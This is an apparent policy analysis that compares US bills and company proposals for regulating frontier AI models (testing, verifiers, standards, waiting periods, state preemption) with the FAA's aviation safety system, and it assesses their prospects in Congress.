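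The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, whereas the FAA's limit on false position reports has no such trade-off. The bill also lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments. These could reduce disagreement between verifiers by specifying which catastrophes to consider and how to value deaths. Requirements that specified this much would in effect be a federal safety standard.

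### Bills that would test models before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. It would improve on current practice mainly if the regulator had to publish its criteria, with a version number, before applying them.

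The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government would set safety standards for models and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

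The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. It makes sense to let CAISI set the limits, because a figure written into the statute could soon be wrong. But CAISI would need a reliable way to measure capability, and a limit on the rate of growth would be especially sensitive to changes in the test. If CAISI replaced its test halfway through a year, it would need to run both versions on the same models to tell real progress from a change in scoring.

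Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would start on 1 September 2028. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, developers would by then need only about one-fifteenth of the compute to match a model from the day the law passed. Part of the delay is hard to avoid because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards, but it does not need 18 months to start collecting reports. Congress could bring the reporting duties into force early and let the regulator issue temporary security standards while it prepared permanent ones.

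Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

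The Commerce Department would write regulations for the process, and the public could normally comment on them. The NSA's recommendations for each model would be more like the special conditions the FAA writes for a novel aircraft. The NSA could use them to respond to a new danger within weeks. But two developers with similar models might get different instructions, and competitors would find it hard to tell why. The Commerce Department could limit this by requiring the NSA to turn recommendations it makes repeatedly into a published standard.

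If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials couldn't block a model by doing nothing. The shipping treaties also treat silence as consent, but the result is usually a new safety rule, whereas here an understaffed agency could let an untested model reach the public. A better rule would let the developer ask a court to order a decision, or allow only a limited release until the NSA finished.

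Senator Maria Cantwell would have NIST write standards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and a NIST standard would bind developers only if the statute or a regulator cited it, preferably by edition.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends that developers continue to write their own safety frameworks. They would certify each year that they had followed them, and publish a report on the risks from their models at least every six months, or more often if progress accelerated. At least once a year, a government agency would review the criteria that determine which developers the law covers, after hearing from industry, academics and civil society.

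An independent evaluator would examine each developer's risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic accepts that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

The framework sets no minimum level of safety for all developers. It says rulemaking could "potentially" help keep guidance current, and lists several ways to limit the agency's discretion. One would let the agency act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. These violations include a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. If both missed the danger, the agency could not act even if its own staff had found it. Public safety would then depend largely on the quality of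 evaluators, although Anthropic acknowledges that a mature market for them does not yet exist.

Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock describes the draft's rulemaking powers as "almost nonexistent." This differs greatly from the aviation model that Amodei recommended in June.

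Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposed requiring risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access," and the government could block models that failed independent tests.

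He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one. Inspectors could check compliance with this rule more easily than with most rules in this field, because it depends mainly on dates. The law would still have to define a new model, or a developer could make many small updates and describe each as the old model. It would also have to specify which uses count as helping to build the next model.

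A wait is useful only if someone examines the model during it. The NSA's review under the American AI Security Act would fit within 60 days, so Congress could combine the review with the wait and extend it to models that companies use internally. But a wait would not give a regulator time to write new standards, because a developer could complete at least four 90-day waits during a single 13-month revision.

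According to thezvi, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that some ideas in Amodei's earlier essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become legislation, which helps explain why the draft bill didn't include them. The draft is therefore out of date as a guide to what Amodei wants, and members of Congress should ask Anthropic for new text before relying on it.

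OpenAI also wants federal rules, and its June blueprint includes a check on new models. Khan points out that this check would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The blueprint would also make developers liable for severe harm, with no general exemption. Khan considers liability essential to the rest of the plan, but the blueprint states it only as a principle and leaves others to define the legal test.

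Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since called for standards to ensure that people remain in control of the future. Calls like this make legislation easier to pass, but they do not show whether OpenAI would accept a standard it disliked. That will become clear only when a regulator proposes one.

### Which parts of aviation's system they copy

All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare include a version of the FAA's power to ground aircraft. The SAFE AI Act and ARI's blueprint also include binding minimum requirements like the FAA's. The MONITOR Act comes closest to copying the type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design.

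The FRONTIER Act copies the way the FAA accepts private standards as means of compliance. The FAA checks each standard against a binding safety requirement and publishes a dated list of those it accepts. The Under Secretary would check a verifier's plan in much the same way, but would have only a broad comparison of benefits and risks to judge it by. The licensing section also would not require the Under Secretary to publish a list.

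Aviation's records are the easiest part to copy and the part that receives the least attention. Neither ARI's blueprint nor Anthropic's framework specifies how long an existing model may follow an old edition. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does so only for changes to the coverage thresholds, which could not take effect until 180 days after publication. A drafter could add the missing rule in one sentence:

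> The regulator must give each edition of a standard a number and an effective date, set a date by which existing models must meet it, and keep earlier editions available to the public.

Congress could add this clause to any of the proposals without settling the harder argument over who should do the testing.

### Objections from industry, states and safety advocates

Some critics fear that federal rules would protect established companies. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator called amuse cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. He argues that a shortage of licensed verifiers would have the same effect as a ban if only three firms qualified and an appointment took nine months.

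Support from a large company doesn't prove that a rule is bad. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and GAO would report each year on the verifier market. As amuse acknowledges, a new company would not need a verifier until its revenue passed the $5 billion threshold. His objection is stronger against a licence for every advanced model, since a newcomer could have no income while it waited for approval. A deadline for decisions, with a right to go to court if the regulator missed it, would reduce that risk.

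Industry groups mostly object to different rules in each state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for small businesses. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. The argument about small businesses is also weak for rules that apply to a handful of very large developers, though those companies could still face a problem if two states required incompatible tests.

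State officials reply that Congress might stop them from acting and then fall behind. The June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state AI laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said of this period that "three years is a lifetime in AI." In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

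The sponsors have since conceded most of this. The July bill would have blocked new state duties only on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised it for generally preserving state authority over how people deploy and use AI. The proposal in Trahan's November summary goes further and would leave stricter state laws in place. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would do the same.

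ARI's blueprint would reduce duplicate work by letting a developer that met a federal requirement automatically satisfy a state requirement on the same conduct, provided the federal one was at least as protective. This works well while both texts stay the same, but each time either government published a new edition, someone would have to compare them again, and the blueprint does not name anyone to do it. The federal regulator could publish a comparison with every edition, as the FAA did when it replaced its rules for small aeroplanes, and courts could still decide disputes.

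Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the objection about authoritarian states would apply even if he didn't.

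A ban would also need much of what the other proposals need, including a test, a pass mark and a procedure for revising both. Officials would have to decide which models are too powerful to control, and there is no accepted way to measure that. A mistake would matter more than under the other proposals, because it would either wrongly ban a model permanently or leave a dangerous one outside the law.

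### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | What binds developers | Who revises it, and when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Minimum standards and the developer's own framework | The regulator, on a fixed cycle of unspecified length | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Each developer writes its framework, the Commerce Department sets minimum contents, and verifiers choose tests | The framework, its required contents and the duty to undergo audits | Commerce reviews the required contents at least yearly, and verifiers update their tests | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
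| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce sets up the evaluations | A developer needs approval before release | The new regulator | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Safety standards, and any limits that CAISI sets on growth in capabilities | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes regulations, and the NSA makes recommendations for each model | The regulations and, in general, the NSA's recommendations | Commerce for the regulations, and the NSA with each review | The NSA |
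| Anthropic's framework | Each developer | The developer's own framework, plus duties to report and to undergo evaluation | The developer, while an agency reviews yearly which developers the law covers | Independent evaluators, and possibly a government agency |
| Aviation, for comparison | The FAA, often citing an industry standard | The FAA's rules and the editions they cite | The FAA, usually after public comment | The FAA and company employees who act for it |

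### The position in Congress

None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, with a possible floor vote on a combined AI package in December.

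Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared, only the SAFE AI Act now has a Republican backer.

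Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Their opposition matters because a broad bill can go to many committees. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight in the House, so its drafters split it into 11 bills.

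Fifty-six votes are also four short of the 60 most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. He has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces," according to CNA. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory frameworks for frontier developers, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

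Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.
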